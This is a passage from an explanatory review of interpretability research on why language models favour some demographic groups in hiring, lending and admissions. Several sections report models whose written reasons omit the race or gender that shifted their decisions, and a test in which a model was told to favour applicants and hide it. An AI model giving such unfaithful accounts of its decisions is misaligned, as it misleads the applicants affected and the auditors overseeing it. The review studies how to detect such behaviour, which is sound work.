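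Circuits can also contain different edges and still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five small models for a simple copying task, in which the model should produce D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They varied only how common the words were. The circuits overlapped by between 0.37 and 0.79 and looked specialised for rare or common words. Makou and colleagues call these apparent differences "phantom specialization", because the edges found for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own range. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most conditions shared gave at least 99 per cent of the circuits' accuracy.

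The recommended test is to try each circuit on the other circuit's task. A circuit found for nationality bias should be tested on gender bias, and one found for "us" should be tested on prompts about "them". Neither of the two bias studies did this, so their claims that the circuits are separate rest only on how much the circuits overlap.

Makou and his co-authors also found a weakness in the faster methods. They mostly used a slower procedure, ACDC, which patches edges one at a time and discards those that hardly change the output. In the larger models, its circuits recovered 79 to 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size from an improved version of edge attribution patching recovered only 2 to 15 per cent, possibly because scoring each edge separately can select edges that don't connect. The 30-edge "us vs. them" circuits may therefore have performed poorly as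 much because of the method as because of how the bias is spread through the network.

Mahale (2026) disagrees that the differences are harmless. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, he ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 Small, for the standard task of identifying which of two named people receives something. About half produced a circuit. He then briefly described each circuit, as a company might in a filing to a regulator, by stating where the behaviour happens and how many parts it involves. The most common description placed the behaviour in many parts of the early layers (41 per cent of circuits), and the second most common placed it in a few parts of the late layers (28 per cent). Two randomly chosen circuits typically shared only 4 per cent of their edges.

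Mahale's circuits also behaved differently from one another. They were right and wrong on the same examples hardly more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Differences in circuit quality probably explain much of the apparent conflict with the copying study. Makou and colleagues chose settings that gave working circuits, whereas many of Mahale's smallest circuits were right only about half the time. His largest were about 95 per cent accurate and agreed on 92 per cent of examples. For most purposes these large circuits did the same thing, although their few errors were on different examples, which his measure counts heavily.

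Circuits agree on where the bias is more often than chance would predict, but not often enough for anyone to rely on a single circuit. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at whether they pointed to early, middle or late layers, 27 per cent of pairs disagreed, compared with 38 per cent for random sets of edges.

Suppose a researcher finds forty attention heads in the accountancy model and shows that patching them removes Olson's advantage of 0.41, in both orders and with new names. The next step is to search again with those heads excluded. If a second set also removes the advantage, either set could help someone correct the model, but the researcher couldn't call one of them the location of the preference. Even if no second set exists, the researcher can't tell from the list of heads whether they respond to the race that a name suggests or to how common the name is.

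## Does an internal representation of race or gender drive the decision?

If a network computes something like "this applicant is probably Black", a pattern in its activations should represent this, and changing only that pattern should change the decision. Researchers look for such patterns mainly by comparing average activations between groups or by training a search on the model's decisions.

### Directions from group averages

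The simpler method runs the model on many prompts that differ only in the person's group, averages the activations for each group at one layer, and subtracts:

d = mean activation for Black names − mean activation for white names

The result is a direction in activation space. Dividing d by its length gives a vector u of length 1, and the product v · u measures how far an activation v lies along this direction. If this value averages 3 for Black names and 1 for white names, an activation with a value of 2.8 looks more like those for Black names.

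Averaging removes random variation between prompts, but not differences that consistently accompany race. If the Black names are also rarer and take more tokens, d will partly reflect rarity and token count.

Once they have a direction, researchers can add a multiple of it to the activations, which is called steering, or remove it altogether. A gentler option, affine concept editing, moves every activation to the midpoint b between the two group averages:

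v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

In the example, b is 2, so activations with values of 2.8 and 1.2 both end up at 2. Everything at right angles to u stays the same.

### A trained search for a subspace

A concept may need more than one axis, and the largest difference between two groups isn't necessarily the one that affects the decision. Distributed alignment search therefore starts from the decision. It takes a target prompt and a source prompt about different applicants, and exchanges part of an activation:

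h′ = (I − P) h(target) + P h(source)

P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace, and I − P keeps the rest. Training adjusts the subspace until the model, given h′, makes the decision it would have made if the target applicant had the source applicant's name. The interchange accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the model makes that decision.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, applied this search to two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. In one task, the models decided whether to admit an applicant to one of 20 universities, given a grade average and the numbers of activities and strong references. In the other, they decided whether to hire an applicant for one of 40 jobs. Each prompt described one applicant and asked for "Yes" or "No", so the order of applicants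 could not affect the answer. Only the first name suggested the applicant's race.

The best interchange accuracies were between 74 and 85 per cent, and Gemma's was the highest. Guessing would be right about half the time, because Nguyen and Tan balanced the test pairs. The exchange worked best at the last token of the prompt and, for Gemma, in the middle layers. Exchanging the whole activation was less accurate for every university, as we would expect if the rest of the activation contains the applicant's qualifications.

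### Percentages of what?

Nguyen and Tan then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all applicants. These are the acceptance rates before and after, in per cent:

| Model and task | | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | before | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 | 13.5 |
| | after | 59.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 | 5.8 |
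| Gemma, hiring | before | 63.8 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 69.5 | 8.6 |
| | after | 66.0 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 66.0 | 5.3 |
| Llama, admissions | before | 56.0 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 50.5 | 14.2 |
| | after | 50.0 | 52.8 | 54.8 | 56.0 | 9.6 |
| Llama, hiring | before | 83.0 | 65.8 | 78.8 | 50.0 | 26.8 |
| | after | 19.8 | 68.8 | 54.5 | 84.5 | 37.8 |

The paper's summary says that Gemma admitted 26 per cent more white than Black applicants, which is a relative difference. In the table, the admission rates are 62.0 per cent for white applicants and 49.8 per cent for Black applicants. The gap is about 12 percentage points, which makes the white rate about 25 per cent higher than the Black rate.

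The reported 37 to 57 per cent reduction in Gemma's bias is also relative, and it refers to the bias score. Nguyen and Tan collect four yes-or-no decisions on each profile, one for each race, with the same qualifications. The score is the standard deviation of those four decisions, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile contributes 0 if all four decisions agree, 43 if they split three to one and 50 if they split two to two. The score of 13.5 before the edit therefore means that between 27 and 31 per cent of profiles got different decisions depending on the applicant's name. After the edit, 12 or 13 per cent still did.

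The acceptance rates show that the edit overshot, which the bias score can't show. In Gemma's admissions decisions, a 12-point gap favouring white applicants became a 5-point gap favouring Black applicants. In Llama's hiring decisions, the edit reversed the order of the groups and widened the gaps. Since every applicant had the same values in the subspace after the edit, any remaining gap must have come from somewhere else, such as dimensions outside the subspace or name tokens that later layers read again.

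A bias score of zero is also meaningless if the model rejects everyone. Gemma did this when Nguyen and Tan deleted the race subspace from its hiring decisions instead of averaging it, and again when they deleted a random subspace of the same size. Instructions were also unreliable. Asking Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3.

### Is a subspace of 500 dimensions an interpretable cause?

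Gemma's subspace has 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, almost a quarter, and Llama's has 1,000 of 3,072. The average activations for four races can differ along at most three independent directions, because any four points fit in a three-dimensional space. Gemma's other 497 dimensions must hold variation within the groups, information unrelated to race, or nothing useful. Nguyen and Tan found that smaller subspaces removed bias better but needed more training examples, so the figure of 500 depends on the amount of training data as well as on the model.

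Choosing 500 dimensions out of 2,048 means setting 774,000 numbers, and for admissions the search had only 2,000 training pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs shows it didn't just memorise these examples, but many other subspaces might work equally well. Researchers have the same problem with circuits.

The label "race" may also be too narrow for this subspace. The search learns to reproduce the effect of exchanging names, whether or not that effect comes from race. If Gemma favored common names, or "Connor" over "Scott", the subspace would have to capture that too. It is more accurate to call it the part of the activation through which names affect the decision.

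If this subspace is an interpretable cause of the bias, editing it should work on new prompts too, but it mostly doesn't. In Gemma, editing the subspace found for admissions reduced the bias in hiring from 7.3 to 2.7, with little change in the overall acceptance rate. But when the same admissions profile appeared as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the edit made Gemma reject nearly everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole activation worked about as well as averaging the subspace. No transfer succeeded for Llama. Exact exchange was even harder to transfer, and a subspace trained on sentences did no better on lists than a random subspace.

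A 500-dimensional subspace that works for one layout is therefore a useful tool for intervention, but it falls well short of an interpretable cause.

### An edit that did transfer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, got much better results with the simpler method. They first showed that a bias that is absent from a plain test can appear in a more realistic one. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and four open models, decided whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. The résumés were real, apart from the names and pronouns, and every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

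In the plain version, the gap between Black and white candidates was under 2 percentage points in the open models. Adding the name, locations and published culture statement of a company such as Meta raised it to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B and produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in the commercial models. The largest gaps in interview rates were about 12 points. They always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, and the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Asking the commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back.

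Karvonen and Marks edited the open models using the average difference between groups in a separate set of 116 artificial scenarios, which covered decisions such as hiring and credit. They scaled each component by how much it normally varies, which protected models with unusually large activations, and then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups. They did this for race and gender at every token and layer. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Mistral's gap had been 11 points, so it shrank by at least 77 per cent.

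Another of their tests helps show whether the direction represents race or only some property of names. They removed the names and added membership of an alumni network at either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. The edit, which was derived from prompts with names, largely removed this gap too. The frequency or token count of first names can't explain that. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals region and prestige, but it is hard to see why a direction based on names would capture those.

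The edit had side effects. Scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5 to 67.0 per cent, which Karvonen and Marks attribute mainly to the correction of bias. But closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group would increase the average by only 6 points, so the edit must also have made this model more lenient towards everyone.

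Closing a gap doesn't prove that the information about race or gender has been removed, either. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that adding a gender direction to Llama 2 7B's activations made words for the other gender more likely in 93 per cent of cases. Yet a newly trained classifier could recover the original gender from the edited activations 99 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent before the edit. The edit probably made this easier because it moved men's and women's activations in opposite directions. Affine editing doesn't have that flaw, but it controls only one axis per attribute, and other axes may carry the information.

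### Why one transferred and the other mostly didn't

The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of edited models | 2 and 3 billion parameters | 12 to 27 billion |
| Groups | four races | two races and two genders |
| Prompts used to find the representation | one layout | 116 varied scenarios |
| Method | trained on the effect of exchanging names | difference between group averages |
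| Dimensions | 500 or 1,000 | one per attribute in each layer |
| Place of the edit | last token, one layer | every token, every layer |
| Test on new prompts | exact exchange and smaller gaps | smaller gaps |

No experiment has varied these one at a time, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. The most likely explanation seems to be where the edit is made. By the last token, the network has already combined the name with the other details and the form of the question, and a new layout could change that combination. Editing every token in every layer changes the information where it first appears, before the layout much affects how the network uses it. Varied prompts should help too, because a direction averaged over 116 scenarios is less likely to include the quirks of any one.

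The disagreement comes partly from the tests. An edit can shrink a gap just by disturbing the information about race, but a successful exchange has to replace that information with exactly the right value. Nguyen and Tan also shrank a gap when they went from admissions to hiring. Karvonen and Marks didn't try an exchange.

### Features that aren't about race

A third way to look for a representation is to use a sparse autoencoder, which doesn't require researchers to choose the concept in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers label each direction, called a feature, based on the kinds of text that activate it. In principle, they could find a feature for "Black applicant" and switch it off.

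In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), Shan and Mueller asked Gemma-2-9B to assign a race to each name in one list and each profession in another. They then switched off the 100 features in each layer that contributed most to the answers about names. This reduced the racial skew in the answers about professions, measured as distance from an even split, by 34.2 per cent. The model still recognised the race associated with a name 92.9 per cent of the time, down from 94.9. Switching off features that were merely correlated with race increased the skew by 24 per cent. So the model can lose part of a stereotype and still recognise race, and a feature correlated with race doesn't necessarily produce the stereotype.

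Of the features Shan and Mueller describe, the most influential respond to dates, numbers, technical writing and programming code. Their suggested explanation is that the model uses formal language as a proxy for competence, which it associates with race. But the features for code and numbers may be responding to the format of the prompts, which were lists of single words with strict instructions to write each answer as a word, a hyphen and a label. When the label had to come before the word, removing the top features made the racial skew worse. The task also differs considerably from choosing between applicants, because the model was told to assign a race to every profession.

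Karvonen and Marks briefly tried to use such features to predict bias. Models seemed to become more biased in realistic prompts if more of their influential features in plain prompts represented race or gender. They drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they couldn't reliably predict which instructions against bias would fail.

### Lending decisions

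Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested larger models on mortgage decisions. They gave five open models, with 7 to 104 billion parameters, 197 simulated applications that differed only in whether the applicant was Black or white. They built a race direction from pairs of sentences such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence about a white man. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations for one group, adjusting the multiple to bring the two groups' interest rates as close together as possible.

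This reduced the average difference in interest rates by about 33 per cent overall and by 72 per cent in the best case, Mistral 7B, where the difference fell from 14 to 3.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). These results are weaker evidence about causes than they seem. Cook and Kazinnik chose the best strength separately for each model and prompt, and zero was among the options, so the average difference could not rise. For Command R, a 34-billion-parameter model, the best strength was always at the edge of the range they searched. The method also requires knowing each applicant's race, because it edits only one group.

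A race direction can affect decisions even in a model that approves both groups at almost the same rate. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found that Gemma-3 12B approved 27.3 per cent of mortgage applicants with white names and 27.1 per cent of otherwise identical applicants with Black names. When the researchers pushed the model's middle-layer activations for approved applicants with white names towards those for applicants with Black names, the model refused nearly all of them. Pushing the activations for refused applicants with Black names the other way rarely led to approval. In Qwen2.5 14B, by contrast, steering mainly changed decisions about applicants with Black names.

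The pushes were up to 40 times the average difference between the groups. Pushes that large show what the network could do with the information, but not what it does with the amount a name normally supplies. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names from the same group, which had much less effect. But those vectors were much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push. A fairer control would use vectors of equal length. Sparse autoencoders at four layers revealed no feature that represented race, even though the direction clearly affected the answers.

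### Why this group, and why only sometimes?

Suppose an edit along a race direction removes Olson's advantage of 0.41 in log-odds, in both orders and with new names. A rough formula shows what that would explain:

g ≈ Δ × w

Here g is the group preference, Δ is the average difference between the groups along the direction, and w is how much the log-odds change for each unit along it. If Δ is 2 and w is 0.2, the preference is 0.4. The edit sets Δ to zero, so g becomes zero whatever the value of w. The edit's success shows that the network used the information, but it doesn't explain why w is positive rather than negative, or why w might be close to zero in one prompt and large in another.

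The direction of the preference changes easily. When names indicated race, Nguyen and Tan's Gemma model admitted 62 per cent of white applicants and 50 per cent of Black ones. When the prompt stated race and omitted names, it admitted 19 per cent of white applicants and 57 per cent of Black ones. The prompt's phrase "They are also White" is unusual in an application and may be partly responsible. Given only a credit score, Command R charged Black applicants 97 basis points less than white ones, but with a full application it charged them 23 basis points more. At low credit scores, Mistral 7B was more confident about approving Black applicants than white ones, but it quoted Black applicants higher rates.

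Karvonen and Marks tried to find out why context triggers the bias but did not settle on a cause. They suspected the diversity language in Meta's culture statement, yet the gap was about as large after they removed that language. A statement from Palantir, another technology company, produced gaps in the same direction.

The racial gap may be wider in the realistic prompts partly because the acceptance rate is lower. Mistral Small 24B accepted 87 per cent of candidates in the plain prompts and 40 per cent in the realistic ones. A small fixed shift in log-odds changes an acceptance rate p roughly in proportion to p(1 − p), which is about twice as large at 40 per cent as at 87. A stricter prompt could therefore widen a gap of 2 points to about 4 without any change in how the network uses race, but this effect alone couldn't produce the observed gap of 11. Reporting the gaps in log-odds would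 show how much of the increase is left to explain.

The best evidence about the direction of the bias comes from comparing models before and after alignment. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on résumés. GPT-3.5 favoured white applicants, as human employers do in field experiments, while every model released from July 2024 onwards showed either no clear gap or one favouring Black applicants. In their study of 29 models, Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of the same model with and without alignment. Alignment increased the advantage of Black candidates from about 2 to 10 per cent more selections (a 413 per cent increase), and that of women from about 3 to 13 per cent (a 396 per cent increase).

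Alignment also increased the same models' response to qualifications by 235 to 352 per cent, so much of the change may be a generally stronger response to anything in a candidate's profile. The models without alignment already leaned slightly the same way, so alignment may have strengthened an existing preference.

Wang and colleagues traced the change inside Olmo-3-32B, whose developers publish its training data. After alignment, being Black or a woman contributed more in favour of hiring in the deeper layers, while being disabled counted against a candidate at the final layer. The alignment data also contained less text arguing for equality for disabled people than for racial or gender equality. This fits the idea that training on such text makes a model favour the groups it discusses, but a correlation across only three groups is weak evidence. The data contained more of this text about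 race than about gender, and the internal shift was larger for race, yet alignment increased the advantage of women more than that of Black candidates. Repeating the alignment with different proportions of text about each group would test the idea directly.

Outside researchers can't yet apply these methods to the newest commercial models because they have no access to the activations. There may also be no clear gap to explain. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found no statistically significant effect of demographic cues on the hiring scores of GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol. Changing those cues altered the shortlists no more than rerunning the same prompt did, so ordinary variation between runs could be hiding a bias.

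A fuller explanation would identify the step between race and the decision. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, propose one candidate, the model's estimate of a person's expertise. To find a direction for expertise, they took the average activation for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Steering along this direction changed hiring rates in three open models. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate rose from 49.6 to 74.6 per cent when they steered towards expertise and fell to 24.8 per cent when they steered away from it. They also report that stating a person's race, gender or income shifts activations along this direction, even where the model's answers show no difference between groups.

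In a model that has a gap, a researcher could swap the names while holding the expertise value fixed. If Olson's advantage of 0.41 then disappeared, we would know that the model favours her because her name raises its estimate of her competence. We would still have to look to the training data to learn why the model came to associate more competence with her name than with the other.

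## Can the model's own words, or its activations turned into words, explain the choice?

If a model chose Claire Olson because her name raised its estimate of her competence, the easiest way to find out would be to ask it. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasons models give are easy to read and usually sound sensible, but the commercial models that showed racial gaps in realistic hiring prompts never mentioned race in theirs. Some newer tools instead translate a model's activations into English.

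### Do the reasons match what moved the decision?

To test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, a researcher changes one factor in the prompt, checks whether the decision changes, and then checks whether that factor appears in the stated reasons. If changing the factor changed the decision but the factor doesn't appear in the reasons, the explanation is unfaithful.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) took this approach. In one common version, described in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the researcher plants a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the answer changes when the hint is removed, the hint mattered. The experiment is clean because the researcher knows in advance what the model's stated reasons should mention, but the results may not carry over to other causes.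 Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only 2 points on more general questions.

In real decisions, researchers haven't planted a factor, so they have to think of possible ones to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. A language model reads 30 applications, proposes attributes that might matter, and writes two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. The model being tested then decides on both versions and gives its reasoning. An attribute counts as an "unverbalized bias" if it shifts the decisions significantly and the model cites it in at most 30 per cent of the pairs where its decisions differ.

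The tests covered seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loan and university admissions tasks. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points, without citing gender or race. Across all three tasks, every gender effect favoured women and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group. The method also found attributes that earlier audits had not looked for. For instance, two Gemma models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone.

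Arcuschin and colleagues' strict statistical thresholds hide borderline cases, so the number of biases they report is a lower bound. They say these effect sizes are lower bounds for the same reason, but keeping only the effects that pass a strict threshold tends to overstate the size of each one.

### Which explanations are unfaithful?

One of their examples shows how hard it is to go from a general result to a particular explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, over 2,500 pairs. The significance test, McNemar's, uses only the pairs in which the decision changed:

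(b − c)² / (b + c)

About 92 more decisions changed in favour of the minority religion than against it, and the published p-value implies that about 350 changed in total. So roughly 220 changed in favour of the minority religion and 130 changed against it. The model cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed.

The other 87.6 per cent may not all be unfaithful, because the model answered each version only once and its answers vary between runs. If chance changes decisions equally often in both directions, as many as 260 of the 350 changes could be due to chance, and in those cases explanations that left out religion omitted nothing. The test shows that religion affected the decisions overall, but it can't identify which applicants were affected unless each version is run many times.

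The study also counts a model as mentioning religion when it dismisses religion as "not a factor". If religion did affect the decision, that explanation would be more misleading than silence, yet the method wouldn't flag it. This affects Grok 4.1 Fast most, because it often comments on demographics. In loan decisions it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues call Grok the most transparent of the seven models, but their procedure drops the attributes a model mentions often and never measures their effect. Frequent mentions of race therefore don't show that the model described its role correctly.

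When the researchers secretly instructed a Gemma model to favour some applicants and hide it, the method caught 85 per cent of the hidden biases and got the direction right each time. However, it can only test attributes that the first model proposes, and those might never include a preference for the surname Taylor over Harris.

### Reasoning can change a choice without explaining it

Reasoning before answering sometimes reduces a bias. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, measured this with a word-association task. The model gets a shuffled list of words about careers and families, and attaches a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" to each. The score is

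share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

It runs from 1 for a complete stereotype to −1 for its reverse. If a model gives Ben six of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words, it scores 0.57. These are the averages over 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 50 runs of each:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
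| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest because it compares the same model with reasoning on and off. The OpenAI result compares two models, which may differ in other ways. The changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant.

Apsel and Jones then tried words that are neutral in themselves but tend to appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" (peace, health) and "cause" (damage, illness). Reasoning didn't reduce these associations in any of the models, so it doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it brings in values from alignment training, which covers race and gender but not the word "cause".

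A model might also recognise a test of stereotypes when it reasons before answering. That would fit the pattern across topics, as reasoning helped most with the link between race and guilt, and least with skin tone and weight, where words such as "dark" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to stereotypes. Two names in an ordinary job prompt are a less obvious cue, so reasoning might help less there. Apsel and Jones didn't analyse the reasoning text, which might have shown whether the models noticed the test.

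Even where reasoning reduces a bias, the text doesn't necessarily explain the bias that remains. In the loan study, Claude Sonnet 4 gave opposite decisions on two applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. In one it treated the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern, and in the other it judged that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The reasoning may well have led to each decision, but it didn't explain why the same ratio looked bad in one case and acceptable in the other.

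So a name can affect the choice by first affecting the argument. To separate this route from a more direct one in the accountancy prompt, a researcher could take the reasoning a model wrote when Olson came first and swap the names throughout the prompt and the reasoning, leaving the arguments unchanged. If the log-odds of "A" hardly move, the names affected the choice through the argument. If the log-odds fall, the model is also responding to the names when it picks the letter. The test needs many samples of reasoning, since the argument may differ between samples.

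Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will give more complete reasons, either. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, with a related model that wasn't. On loans, their filter removed 97.0 and 97.2 per cent of the proposed attributes because the models mentioned them too often, and both models had the same number of unverbalized biases.

### Can a model learn to explain itself?

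A developer could instead train a model to report the causes of its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues needed thousands of behaviours with known causes to do this, so they built a system that looks for odd behaviour and edits the prompt to investigate the cause. For example, Gemma-3 27B misread a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". After the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts.

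They then trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved a lot, including on planted hints, which were not in the training data. But when Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same facts about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as accurately as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. The models seem to have learned general facts about their behaviour, as an outside observer could, and there was no sign that they used their own computation to make the predictions.

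Open-ended explanations helped weaker models predict what the trained model would do, but misled stronger ones because they included confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An auditor who trains a model to explain its hiring decisions might therefore get reasons that are more convincing but no more accurate.

### Turning activations into text

Activation-to-text tools start from the numbers inside the network. One kind, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls an activation oracle, is a lightly retrained copy of the model that answers questions about activations. Another kind, the natural language autoencoder, needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy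 receives an activation in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, which the researchers score as

1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared distance of the activation from the average activation)

with both quantities averaged over many activations. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Both copies first practise on summaries of text that another Claude model wrote, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Without this practice, some early runs produced garbled text that still allowed good reconstructions. Full training raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

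A description can reach such a score without mentioning a group preference. Suppose information about race accounts for 0.5 per cent of the variation in the activations. A description that omits it loses at most about 0.005 on the score, yet that information could determine which of two equally qualified accountants the model chooses. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar mismatch in Qwen3-8B. As training continued, the reconstructions kept improving while the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written or how the model solved a maths problem.

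The tools can still reveal information about groups. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions mention traits such as a user's gender when the context implies them. Bazzani and Mossing tested Qwen3-8B on English essays by native speakers of nine languages. The model identified the writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays themselves, under almost every wording of the question. The activations evidently contained information that the model's direct answers didn't reflect well, but this doesn't show that the information affected any decision.

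### How far can anyone trust the descriptions?

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more often right than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

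Researchers disagree about whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant during training in Claude models. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased with standard training, and proposed a different training objective to limit this. The two studies used different models and measures, so both could be right. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having another model reward true statements and penalise false ones in a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

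All these checks compare a description with the text the model was reading. An explanation of bias would need a statement such as "the model regards this candidate as less competent," which can't be checked against that text.

Researchers can partly test claims like that by editing the description. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, so the descriptions can capture something that affects the output, although the method is imprecise.

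Their most relevant case for group preferences involves nationality. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian answer. The descriptions led the researchers to a cause in the training data, which included examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues are less impressed by the descriptions, because they found that Claude Opus could propose the causes in this and three other published cases from a summary of the behaviour alone.

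### From a description to a cause

The same researchers ran a stricter test of what the tools add. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone, for either of the two models under study. The same was true when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly presented one as the cause of the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

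A group preference would be harder still. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if by 15 or less. Swapping the names in the accountancy prompt lowers the probability of "A" from 0.90 to 0.80, a 10-point drop that they would count as ineffective.

Bazzani and Mossing ran into the same problem with planted hints. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked, and used the descriptions of its activations to judge whether the mark caused a mistake on the last question. Performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and better versions of the tool didn't help. One possibility they raise is that activations carry little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, an activation could show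 that the model took Jefferson for a Black woman, but not whether it would have chosen her under another name.

Anthropic is investing in these tools anyway, partly because written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey describes translating activations into text as tractable, but says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production.

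The evaluations in these studies cover hints, hidden objectives, invented facts and traits of a writer or user, but none tests whether a description can explain a preference between people from different groups. The accountancy prompt would be a reasonable first test. A researcher could collect descriptions for many pairs of names, in both orders, and look for themes that differ between the groups. If the descriptions for Olson mentioned competence more often, the researcher could edit that theme out and convert the edit into a change in the activation, no larger than the change the names normally produce. The researcher could then check whether her advantage of 0.41 shrinks more than it does after a random change of the same size.

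## What does it mean when no interpretable cause is found?

Suppose a research team has tried all these methods on the accountancy model. Swapping the names reliably changes the log-odds, in both orders and with 20 names per group. But when the team tests race, name frequency, token count and perceived competence separately, none of them accounts for Olson's advantage of 0.41. Failing to find a cause can mean several different things, so it doesn't show that the preference has no explanation. Employers and courts may have to act before anyone knows which is true.

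### Every step can be replayed

In one sense, the choice is fully explainable, because anyone with the weights can rerun the prompt and record every multiplication that leads to log-odds of 2.20.

The usual reply is that replaying a model's computation doesn't explain its preference. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, so a prompt of 60 tokens takes about a trillion. Reading a record of them at one operation per second would take 30,000 years. Someone who read it all still wouldn't know which steps caused the preference, because swapping the names changes almost every number from the first name onwards. They also couldn't use the record to predict what the model will do with a new name without running the model again.

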